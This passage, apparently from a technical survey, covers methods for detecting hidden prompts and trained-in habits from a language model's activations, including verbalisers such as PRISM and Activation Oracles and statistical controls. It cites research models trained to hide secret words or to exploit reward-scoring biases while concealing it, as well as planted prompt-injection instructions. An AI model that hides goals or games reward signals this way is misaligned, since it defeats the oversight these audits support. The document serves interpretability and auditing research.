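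Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can fit the data better by shifting its activations towards baking all the time. Consistent with this, undoing the shift made the models worse at predicting their training data and made two of the three tested better at predicting ordinary text.

The subtraction makes sense only if the two models represent information in similar ways, which is plausible when one developed from the other but not when they are unrelated. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors extracted after just 0.22% of OLMo-3's initial training could still steer the finished chat model, which suggests that some of this similarity lasts through training. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of initial training. A very early checkpoint would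 therefore be a noisy baseline, and the observer should use the latest one from before the suspected training.

This approach works best when the training was narrow. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad chat training. When they mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject.

A travel assistant fine-tuned on thousands of transcripts that favor trains would be a difficult case even without such mixing. All the transcripts are about travel, but the preference for trains affects only some recommendations, so the average difference would mostly represent travel. To isolate the preference, the observer would need a second model fine-tuned on similar transcripts that don't favor trains.

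## Turning activations into a written instruction

The simplest way to put an extracted vector into words is the logit lens, which converts the vector into a ranking of tokens, but the ranking is often meaningless. Verbalisers, language models that take activations as input, can write whole sentences. These are more informative but can contain fabricated details.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the vectors $w_i$ that normally turn a model's final state into a logit for each token $i$, and applies them to the state $h_\ell$ after an earlier layer:

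$$s_i = w_i \cdot N(h_\ell)$$

Here $N$ is the normalisation the model applies before computing its output. The tokens with the highest scores are those the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. The observer can also replace $h_\ell$ with an extracted vector to see which tokens the vector promotes. The method requires the model's weights but no training.

The method fails when later layers have to process the vector before it affects the output. Suppose the fixed vector for "train" is (2, 0, 0) and the one for "coach" is (0, 2, 0). Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives the vector (1, 0, 0) a score of 2 for "train" and 0 for "coach". The vector (0, 0, 1) scores 0 for both. But if a later layer adds (1, 0, 0) whenever the third coordinate is 1, then (0, 0, 1) also makes the model favour trains.

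### Vectors that steer but are unreadable

This failure is common in practice. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 simple tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average final-token activation with demonstrations minus the average without them. Nadaf calls these function vectors, but they are difference-in-means vectors. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf extracted a vector with each template and tested it on the other seven, which gave 56 ordered pairs per task and model, or 4,032 in total.

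The vectors generally worked well across templates. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors were 74% accurate both on their own template and on the others. Opiełka and colleagues found little similarity between vectors from open and multiple-choice questions, but Nadaf's templates all take the same kind of answer.

Vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish translations steered with over 90% accuracy, but their 50 highest-scoring tokens in the lens were incoherent and included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". Averaged over tasks, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top tokens were correct answers, depending on the model. This isn't surprising, because a vector that works for every verb can't promote the past tense of one particular verb. But the tokens didn't reveal the task either, which is a bigger problem for an observer. The one partial exception was the task of giving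 a word's first letter, where about 82% of the top tokens on the base Llama model were single characters.

Nadaf also applied the lens to activations without steering, to see whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens at any layer. Each method counted as successful if its accuracy was above 10%. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, only the lens succeeded in three, and neither did in one. In the remaining ten, steering worked although the lens could not decode the answer. The most striking case was capital cities on the base Llama model, where steering reached 88.0% at layer 4 and the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

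The size of that gap probably depends partly on the scoring. The lens succeeds only if it ranks the answer's first token in the top ten, whereas steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens. Even when applied to the steered model, the lens scored at most 7.8% on capitals. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual prediction, so a model about to name the right capital should score highly there. If Nadaf's figure includes that layer, the steered model must often have started with a different token from the one the lens was scored on.

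Nadaf then tried two stronger decoders. The first was a tuned lens, which adjusts each activation to resemble the final layer's before applying the lens:

$$T_\ell(h) = (1 + \delta_\ell)\odot h + b_\ell$$

The trained vectors $\delta_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ rescale and shift each coordinate. Nadaf counts 14 undecodable cases in this check, not ten, and 13 of them remained undecodable. But this version of the tuned lens can't mix coordinates, so it would miss an answer that a layer stores in a different direction.

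The second was a probe, a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the activation and tested on new inputs. A probe can do well just by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf trained a control probe on shuffled answers. The real probe had to beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. It did so in five of the original ten cases, which shows that the activations contained information about the answer that the lens had missed.

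The other five are weaker evidence that the answer was absent. Three of them involve naming an object's colour. The control probes already had the right colour in their top ten 88% to 99% of the time, so the real probe had little or no room to do better, whatever the activations contained.

The lens is still worth trying, because it takes very little compute and a preference for trains may directly raise the score of the word "train". But a high score for "train" would not show whether the instruction was to recommend trains or just mention them, and the vector could still be useful even if the lens produces an incoherent list of words.

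### Training a verbaliser to answer questions

Patchscopes, an early alternative, inserts an activation into a model's input in place of a word and has the model continue a sentence about it. This is unreliable because activations from the middle layers are very different from the vectors the model normally receives as input. Training a verbaliser on activations reduces the problem.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a copy of the target model to answer questions about the target's activations. For each training example, they put an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, before an ordinary message. Another model wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". If $H$ is the set of activations, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer, training minimises

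$$-\log p(a \mid H, q)$$

In some examples, Pan and colleagues left out the activations at the instruction's own tokens so that the verbaliser couldn't learn to copy it. The verbaliser instead had to rely on the information that attention had carried from the instruction to later tokens. An observer who can't read the hidden prompt is in much the same position.

In the main test, a hidden prompt told the model to pretend to be a famous person. The verbaliser received only activations from the user's messages, and GPT-4 used its answers to choose from a list of 25 people. When all 25 were scientists, accuracy was 92%. Pan and colleagues report an advantage of 18.7 percentage points over GPT-4 reading the whole conversation. But a method got another conversation as evidence whenever it chose the wrong person, and a real observer wouldn't know when to ask for one.

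LatentQA's training data cover only goals, personas and facts stated in the prompt. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists generalisation beyond these data as one of LatentQA's main difficulties.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, addressed this by adding two kinds of training data. One consists of yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. The other requires the verbaliser to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations, which needs no human labels. The full training set has about a million examples. To insert an activation $v_i$, they add it to the verbaliser's own state $h_i$ at a placeholder token, after rescaling it to the same length:

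$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The oracles could describe habits learned in training, even though they had never received activations from a fine-tuned model. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, which hid an instruction in encoded text, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%.

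Activation Oracles usually give an answer even when they have little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that sampling several answers helps identify the reliable ones. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, the answers were right 94.3% of the time.

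An oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No" can be more informative than its answer. One oracle answered "No" so often that it detected sycophancy with only 50% accuracy. But when Bauer and colleagues compared its scores for the two answers, it ranked a sycophantic example above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. An observer who asks whether the assistant favours trains should therefore compare the probability of "Yes" between activations recorded with the hidden line and baseline activations.

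The quality of an oracle's answers also depends on which activations it receives. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning, its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. They also improved the training data, used activations from several layers at once and inserted the activations more strongly. Together, these changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The oracles still often invented details.

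### Training without labelled answers

Question-and-answer training requires somebody to know what an activation contains. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by training two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained both to reduce the reconstruction error:

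$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

Here $V$ is the verbaliser, $z$ is its description and $R$ is the reconstructor. The idea is that a description can produce a good reconstruction only if it contains much of the information in the activation. The reported score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

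The score is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation $\bar{h}$, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. Before this training, both models learn from summaries written by Claude, which brings the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. Without this stage, some early runs degenerated into garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The main practical test was an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its responses, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent with a natural language autoencoder could find this root cause of the model's habits without access to the training data. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model described the exploitation of scoring biases, but one for a layer two thirds of the way through described only individual habits.

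The descriptions contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading and found that general themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. For the travel assistant, repeated mentions of rail travel would be better evidence than an exact quoted instruction.

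### Describing averages and differences

All of these verbalisers can accept an averaged vector, because it has the same number of coordinates as a single activation, but it is much less certain that they will describe it correctly. LatentQA and Activation Oracles learn from activations at individual tokens, and a natural language autoencoder learns from one activation at a time. An average over many responses may not resemble any of the activations used in training.

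Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders rescale their input to a fixed length, which creates a further problem when an instruction has little effect. If the line about trains hardly changes the activations, the difference between the two averages will be short and may be mostly noise. Rescaling makes that noise as large as a real effect, and the verbaliser may describe it just as fluently. The observer should therefore split the queries in half, compute the difference for each half, and check that the two results are similar before giving either to a verbaliser.

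Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on differences in activations between fine-tuned models and their originals. They say these are the same vectors Minder and colleagues' method uses, which would make them averages over many texts, but their illustration shows a difference on a single prompt. An AI agent using the oracle's descriptions did about as well as one using Minder and colleagues' method, and could generally identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice.

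*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, from October 2026, tests more directly whether adding and subtracting activations gives a meaningful description. The researchers used analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They computed

$$h(\text{king}) + h(\text{woman}) - h(\text{man})$$

and gave the result to the verbaliser. Across four models and about 30,000 analogies, the description named the missing fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The result was nearly as good for analogies where the third word alone didn't bring up the answer. This suggests that subtracting a baseline can remove shared content from the description, at least for single words.

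The researchers then took models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word and described how each one's activations differed from the original model's at each token position. The descriptions included the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. But some words, particularly "book", appeared for every model they tested, so comparing descriptions across several models is important.

The secret word appeared most often at tokens before the user's message, where the difference is the same for every user prompt. This makes the method convenient for finding a habit acquired in training, but it doesn't have the same advantage with a hidden prompt, which can only affect the tokens after it.

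Natural language autoencoders did less well at identifying broader changes. The researchers scored them and other methods from 1 to 5 on three models trained to give harmful advice. Minder and colleagues' method averaged 3.55, Activation Oracles 3.18 and natural language autoencoders 2.67, while an agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The autoencoders' descriptions usually began with a text's genre and format and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing, so the agent reading them often missed it.

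Further training on differences can help. The researchers rewarded two autoencoders for good reconstructions and for naming the right secret word, then tested them on secret words not used in training. The share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

These experiments support describing differences between activations, but none of them averages activations over many responses. For now, it is safer to describe individual activations from many responses, do the same for baseline responses, and look for claims that appear much more often with the hidden instruction. The observer can also describe the averaged difference and use the description to suggest candidate instructions.

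### Listing several instructions with PRISM

A hidden prompt often contains several instructions, and a general description may mention only the most obvious one. Gressel and colleagues trained PRISM to list them all. Their main version works on Qwen3.5-9B:

1. The software records activations at layer 16 for the last 128 tokens of one response. It doesn't record any at the prompt's own tokens.
2. A trained linear layer converts each activation into a vector that the model can receive as input.
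3. A copy of the model with small trained adjustments reads the 128 vectors and writes a bulleted list of instructions. It gets no question and no text from the prompt or response.

Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, PRISM learns to reproduce lists of instructions that Qwen3.5-9B extracted from about 280,000 prompts. Of 180 list items checked by hand, 176 were correct. But supervised training penalises correct instructions that are worded differently from those in the list, and it doesn't specifically penalise the two most important errors, omitting an instruction and inventing one.

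The next stage therefore uses reinforcement learning. PRISM writes six lists for each example, a language-model judge compares them with the real list, and training makes the better ones more likely. If $I$ is the real list and $\hat{I}$ is PRISM's list, the coverage rate is the share of real instructions that PRISM recovered:

$$\text{Cvg} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{s \in I}\mu(s;\hat{I})$$

The hallucination rate is the share of PRISM's items that match nothing in the real list:

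$$\text{Hall} = \frac{1}{|\hat{I}|}\sum_{\hat{s} \in \hat{I}}\big(1-\mu(\hat{s};I)\big)$$

The function $\mu$ is 1 if the instruction has a match in the other list and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$r = \text{Cvg} - 0.4\,\text{Hall} - P$$

The length penalty $P$ is 0.15 for each item above 1.5 times the real number of instructions or below half that number. Suppose the travel assistant's prompt has five instructions, and PRISM lists three of them plus one that isn't in the prompt. Coverage is 3/5 = 0.6, the hallucination rate is 1/4 = 0.25, and the reward is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A list with only "answer travel questions" has a coverage of 0.2 and no hallucinations, but it is 1.5 items too short, so its reward is 0.2 − 0.225 = −0.025.

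In practice, the judge can also award half marks, and it counts fewer items as hallucinations than the formula implies. It accepts an item if the prompt or response supports it, or if the item describes the right kind of constraint but gets a detail wrong, so a low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that the details are right.

### How well PRISM works

Gressel and colleagues tested PRISM on 1,000 prompts, split evenly between four types: ordinary tasks, prompts with several constraints, hidden objectives, and instructions that an attacker had planted in a document or similar source. They kept only hidden objectives and planted instructions that the target model followed. They also retrained LatentQA and Activation Oracles on the same target model, and had GPT-5.5 read the response without any activations. The table shows coverage:

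| Method | Ordinary tasks | Several constraints | Hidden objectives | Planted instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.767 |
| PRISM, supervised stage only | 0.971 | 0.661 | 0.599 | 0.531 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.5, response text only | 0.919 | 0.444 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.590 |
| Activation Oracles, retrained | 0.898 | 0.398 | 0.417 | 0.429 | 0.536 |
| LatentQA, retrained | 0.767 | 0.311 | 0.366 | 0.325 | 0.442 |

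PRISM's average hallucination rate was 0.020. It outperformed the other verbalisers partly because it was trained to write lists of instructions, while they were trained to answer questions and tended to summarise the task. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more useful for deciding whether to use activations. On ordinary tasks, the response text was nearly enough to recover the instructions, but PRISM recovered far more of the constraints and hidden objectives than GPT-5.5 did.

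Average coverage can be misleading when only one instruction matters. A list that recovers four of the travel assistant's five instructions has a coverage of 0.8 even if the missing one is the line about trains. Gressel and colleagues therefore also scored the covert and planted instructions separately. PRISM recovered 76.0% of these, GPT-5.5 54.6%, and Activation Oracles 44.8%.

The same judge scored the test and supplied the training rewards, so PRISM might have learned to produce lists that this judge scores highly but another would not. To check, Gressel and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score the same lists. PRISM's coverage fell only slightly, to 0.735, and its hallucination rate rose to 0.051. It still did much better than Activation Oracles, whose coverage was 0.503.

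PRISM also worked on new sources of data, with a coverage of 0.772 on 24,953 examples from three public collections of planted instructions. Versions trained for other models had lower coverage, at 0.709 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.617 for Ministral 3 8B.

### Reading the prompt through the response

PRISM receives activations only from response tokens, but attention can carry information from the prompt to those tokens. To measure this effect, Gressel and colleagues recomputed the activations for the same responses while preventing the response tokens from attending to the prompt. Average coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.538. It fell by about half for hidden objectives, from 0.646 to 0.328, but only from 0.977 to 0.930 for ordinary tasks.

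The response's words were the same in both conditions, so part of the information PRISM normally uses must come from the prompt through attention. When attention to the prompt is blocked, the activations depend only on the response's words, and PRISM does slightly worse than GPT-5.5 does from reading the same words. How much of the information comes from the prompt is uncertain, because PRISM was never trained on activations with blocked attention, which may account for some of the drop.

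This access to the prompt helps find hidden text. A line that raises the share of replies recommending trains from 50% to 60% is almost impossible to detect from a single reply, but the activations behind that reply may still contain the line's meaning. PRISM might therefore list it after far fewer replies than an observer would need if they only counted train recommendations. Gressel and colleagues didn't test preferences this slight.

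However, finding an instruction in the activations doesn't show that the model followed it. In both training and testing, Qwen3.5-9B extracted the correct list from the prompt before the target model responded. PRISM therefore gets full credit for listing an instruction even if the model ignored it.

This also happens in practice. On WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, the target model did not comply with any of 1,500 prompts, yet PRISM recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions from its responses. If PRISM lists "lean slightly towards the train", the line is probably in the prompt, but the observer still has to count recommendations to find out whether the line affects them.

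PRISM is also less suited to instructions that aren't written down. Its training lists contain instructions stated in a prompt, so there is little reason to expect it to describe a preference that the model acquired in training or inferred from past conversations.

PRISM processes one response at a time and has no built-in way to combine several. Its coverage rose from 0.528 to 0.767 when it used the last 128 tokens of a response instead of the last 16. An observer could run PRISM on many responses, count how often each instruction appears, and compare the counts with those for responses without the hidden prompt. This would filter out instructions that PRISM only occasionally makes up, but it would not recover an instruction that PRISM misses every time.

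## Testing whether the recovered instruction is right

Suppose an observer concludes that the travel assistant has a hidden rule to slightly favour the train. This could mean that roughly those words are in its prompt, that a model given those words behaves the same way, that the words predict its replies, or that a particular vector inside the model produces the preference. A result can support one of these claims while another is false.

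### Four claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The text matches the original | Recover planted instructions and have a judge compare each recovered text with the original | The text matches its own original far more often than it matches other planted instructions |
| The text reproduces the behaviour | Give the text to a model without the hidden instruction and ask new queries | The behaviour is as frequent as with the original |
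| The text predicts responses | Compute the probability of new responses under the text and under rival texts | The text has a higher average log-likelihood than every rival |
| The vector causes the behaviour | Add the vector without the instruction, and remove it with the instruction | The behaviour appears in the first case and weakens in the second |

The first test requires a known original, so in a real investigation the observer can only measure how well the method recovers planted instructions and assume it does about as well on the real one. The judge also needs checking, because a vague text such as "be a helpful travel assistant" could match many originals. With 20 planted instructions, the observer can also have the judge compare each recovered text with the 19 wrong originals. If the judge accepts many of the 380 wrong pairs, its acceptance of the right pairs is weak evidence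 that the method recovered the instructions.

Execution accuracy is one form of the second test. For the travel assistant, the observer should compare rates and include queries where the rule shouldn't matter. The real instruction applies only when the train and the coach are about equally good, so if a recovered text also changes the advice when the coach is much better, it has the rule's scope wrong.

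The third test requires many responses that were not used in the search. On balanced queries, the correct instruction beats an empty prompt by an average of 0.020 nats per reply, with a standard deviation of 0.199 between replies. The expected advantage is therefore only about one standard error after 100 new replies, and about 3.2 after 1,000. The test should compare the recovered instruction with an empty prompt, a plain description of the assistant, and a close alternative such as "lean slightly towards the earlier arrival".

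For the fourth test, removing a vector is different from adding its opposite, which could push the model past its normal state and create a preference for coaches. A safer method is to return the activation $h$ to its baseline value along the vector. If $v$ has length 1 and $b$ is the average of $h \cdot v$ without the instruction, the new activation is

$$h' = h + (b - h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the current value is 8 and the baseline average is 5, this subtracts 3 units of $v$. The train rate should then fall from 60% towards 50%. If it doesn't, the vector may still be able to cause the preference, but the model has another way of producing it.

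### Passing one test and failing another

A recovered text can match an instruction that the model never followed. Gressel and colleagues report that PRISM recovered 87.1% of the adversarial instructions in 300 prompts from a benchmark called DeceptionBench, although the target model complied with only 9 of those prompts. A garbled prompt can also reproduce a behaviour without resembling the original prompt. And a prompt can predict responses well without reproducing the behaviour of interest. The gibberish prompt, for example, closed 63% of the loss gap but hardly changed which animal the model named as its favourite.

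A vector can separate two conditions without controlling the behaviour. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which people share something they have made and want either recognition or criticism. In Qwen2.5-3B, a linear classifier trained on activations at layer 24 identified what the sender wanted 100% of the time, but adding the difference-in-means vector from that layer didn't make the model respond accordingly. Kwon then added the classifier's weight vector at layer 30 instead. When the sender wanted recognition, the share of replies without unrequested feedback rose from 65% to 98%. Kwon changed both the layer and the type of vector, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

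A vector can also produce the measured behaviour for the wrong reason. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested vectors meant to stop models from agreeing with a user's mistakes. It used 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the vectors improved the answers when the user was wrong, but in three they made the answers worse when the user was right. In those three cases, the vectors probably made the model disagree with the user regardless of the facts. Testing only prompts in which the user was wrong would not have revealed this.

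### Models with no planted instruction

Suppose a method recovers 16 of 20 planted instructions. With $\hat{p} = 0.8$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval for the true recovery rate is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives an interval of about 58% to 92%, assuming the 20 instructions are independent and of the kind the observer expects to meet. SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, but those were five runs for each of four animals, so they provide weaker evidence about other instructions than 20 different ones would.

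The recovery rate also doesn't measure how often the method reports an instruction that isn't there. Suppose one model in ten has an implicit instruction, and the method detects 80% of these but also reports an instruction in 15% of the models without one. Among 1,000 models, it would find 80 of the 100 real instructions and report false ones in 135 of the other 900 models. Only 80 of its 215 reports, or 37%, would be correct.

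| False alarms | Positive findings that are right, if one model in ten has an instruction | If one in two has an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 37% | 84% |
| 5% | 64% | 94% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% |

Uncertainty about the detection rate matters much less. If that rate were anywhere from 58% to 92%, the 37% would only shift to between 30% and 41%. The observer should therefore devote much of the testing to clean models. If a method raises no false alarms on 20 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (a 95% upper limit). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

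A clean model used for comparison should match the suspect model in everything except the instruction. The reader or verbaliser must also be asked the same question about both models, because a model asked to name a hidden instruction will usually name one even when none exists.

Published success rates often cover only models that have a hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent investigates a model and makes ten predictions, and it succeeds if any of them describes the behaviour. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but success rates on these models can't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Allowing ten predictions also makes a lucky match more likely. If a vague prediction had a 5% chance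 of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independent predictions passed would be about 40%.

### Shuffled responses

Shuffling the responses breaks their link to the instruction. The observer pools the responses collected with and without the hidden instruction, splits them at random into two groups, and repeats the whole recovery, including any choice of layer or filter. Any instruction recovered from these groups is an artefact of the method.

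A classifier can do better than guessing even on shuffled labels. Kwon's classifier chose between two classes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, but its accuracy on shuffled labels reached 61% at one layer. Kwon therefore compared the accuracy on real labels with the accuracy on shuffled labels instead of with 50%.

For a difference-in-means vector built from matched pairs, shuffling means reversing the sign of each pair's difference $d_i$ at random:

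$$v_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i d_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \pm 1$$

A shuffled vector is usually short, but observers rescale it to the real vector's length before comparing the two vectors' effects. Rescaling can undo the shuffling. For example, if all the differences were identical, every rescaled shuffled vector would equal the real vector or its opposite.

Luo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with a vector that steers Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy. Of 320 shuffled vectors, 25.3% had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, and these had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. The real vector narrowly failed this control at the 1% level (p = 0.016), partly because some of the shuffled vectors were so similar to it. Using more pairs wouldn't necessarily lower the cosines, since a shuffled vector's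 component along the real one shrinks at the same rate as its total length.

Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines along with the result. An observer can also compare the lengths of the real and shuffled averages before rescaling. If the instruction has a consistent effect, the real average will be much longer.

### Random and competing vectors

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so the observer should compare the extracted vector with random ones of equal size. Luo and colleagues argue that equal length isn't a fair match, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. They instead adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount:

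$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

With $\kappa$ held near 0.1, the sycophancy vector changed the model's score by 4.23. Random vectors changed it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much, and none of the 320 had as large an effect as the real vector. But among all the control vectors, those with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the real one had 73% of its effect. Having a larger effect than random vectors therefore shows that the direction matters, but it doesn't show that the observer has found exactly the right one.

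The number of random vectors limits how strong the evidence can be. Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B on 24 messages, and the model gave feedback on 17 of them when steered towards criticism and on 3 when steered towards recognition, a difference of 14. The best of 48 random vectors of equal length produced a difference of 13. The p-value is therefore 1/49, or 0.02, the lowest possible with 48 vectors, even though the margin was only one reply. When Kwon repeated the test on whether people wanted support or practical help, random vectors did at least as well as the real one, and he reports this as a null result.

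The format of the answers also affects the result. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. The steering vectors' average advantage over the random ones was 4.94 standardised units with the original answers and about zero with the answers reversed.

Random vectors also can't show whether a vector represents one instruction or a whole category of them. To test this, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, compared vectors for two opposing instructions. One instruction was to reason like a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows, and the other was to reason like a utilitarian, who judges it by the welfare it produces. They scored every response from 0 to 1 for each kind of reasoning. Written instructions pushed the two scores apart by 0.75 to 1 point, but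 the vectors moved both scores the same way in all three models tested.

Xu and Sun decided beforehand that a difference of less than 1/12 of a point between the two vectors would be too small to be useful. Every difference in the main experiment was below that margin. At the lower steering strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical responses in a fifth to more than half of cases.

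The two vectors were nearly the same because both instructions ask the model to apply some ethical framework. If $s$ is the part they share, they can be written as

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d$$

The part that distinguishes the two vectors, $d$, made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length, so the cosine between them was about 0.84 to 0.90. The problem depends on the instructions. Vectors built in the same way for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did steer the model towards their own tones.

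For the travel assistant, the competing vector would come from the instruction to lean slightly towards the coach. If both vectors make the assistant recommend the train more often, the observer's vector probably represents something like "have a preference about transport".

### Split-half agreement

An observer can check whether there is enough data by splitting the queries in half and comparing the vectors from the two halves. The baseline has to be split as well, because its errors would otherwise be shared by both vectors and make them look more alike. In the earlier example with 200 queries and an equally noisy baseline, the full vector has a cosine of 0.89 with the true direction. If each half of the queries has its own half of the baseline, the two vectors have an expected cosine of 0.67, which gives the correct estimate of 0.89 for the full vector. If both halves use the whole baseline,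 the expected cosine rises to 0.82, and the estimate is 0.95, which is too high.

Even when agreement is high, collecting the data another way may give a different vector, since some of Braun's prompt types gave nearly perpendicular ones. Biologists face the same problem when they average the effects of editing a gene over many cells. *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (2026) treats agreement between random halves of the cells only as a check on sampling precision. It tests reproducibility by comparing different guide molecules that target the same gene. An observer can do the equivalent by extracting the vector again with new wordings and formats.

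### A reader given only the text

A method that uses activations should recover more than one that uses only the text, such as a classifier that counts words. Kwon's 120 messages used eight phrasings for each intention, and each pair of messages ended with the same sentence. Kwon trained the classifiers on seven phrasings and tested them on the eighth. The word-counting classifier got 48%, which is no better than guessing, while the activation classifier got 100% at layer 24. When the same phrasings appeared in training and testing, the activation classifier scored 100% at every layer. With new phrasings, its accuracy at layer 6 fell to 74%, so some of its success with repeated phrasings came only from recognizing words.

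This control rules out word overlap, but it doesn't show that the activations contain anything that isn't in the text. A person reading "I'd rather hear the flaws now" would also know what the sender wants. The stronger control is to have a capable language model read the same text.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to questions from earlier tests of verbalisers, such as naming a country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% when given only the input text and the question. A LatentQA verbaliser given the activations also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the model scored 68% from the text alone and the LatentQA verbaliser scored 61%. High scores on these questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser reads anything beyond the input.

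Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a target model on facts about fictional people that weren't in the verbaliser's training data. When the facts fitted stereotypes associated with the people's names, the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and invented facts, both methods scored zero on every question. In the reverse test, the researchers fine-tuned the verbaliser on the facts instead of the target model. The verbaliser still gave those facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question, although the target's activations couldn't have contained them.

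The implications for an observer depend on where the instruction comes from. If it's in a hidden prompt, the goal is to read the input from the activations, and the fair comparison is with a model that sees only the visible query and the response. PRISM recovers more than GPT-5.5 does from the response alone, and it recovers less when the response tokens can't attend to the prompt. But Gressel and colleagues report no comparison with a model that also sees the query. If the instruction is a trained habit, the results on fictional people are a serious warning that the verbaliser may fill in what is typical. Verbalisers don't always fail at this, though, since Activation Oracles have named secret words that models learned in training.

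Another control removes the clues in the response. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a test in which a user asks for a hint about a secret word and the researchers force every model to give the same neutral reply. Any correct answer from the oracle must then come from the activations. For the travel assistant, the observer could force identical replies with and without the hidden line and check whether the verbaliser mentions trains more often when the line is present.

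### Why causal tests are fragile

Steering success depends heavily on the model and the settings. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 simple tasks such as antonyms and translation. For each combination of model and task, they compared accuracy under steering with accuracy after five demonstrations:

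| Method | Combinations that reached half of the demonstration accuracy | Combinations that reached 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

These figures are generous, because they use the best layer for each combination and, in the second row, the best number of heads and steering strength. Sometimes the best settings were far from the usual ones. For capital cities in Mistral 7B, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model.

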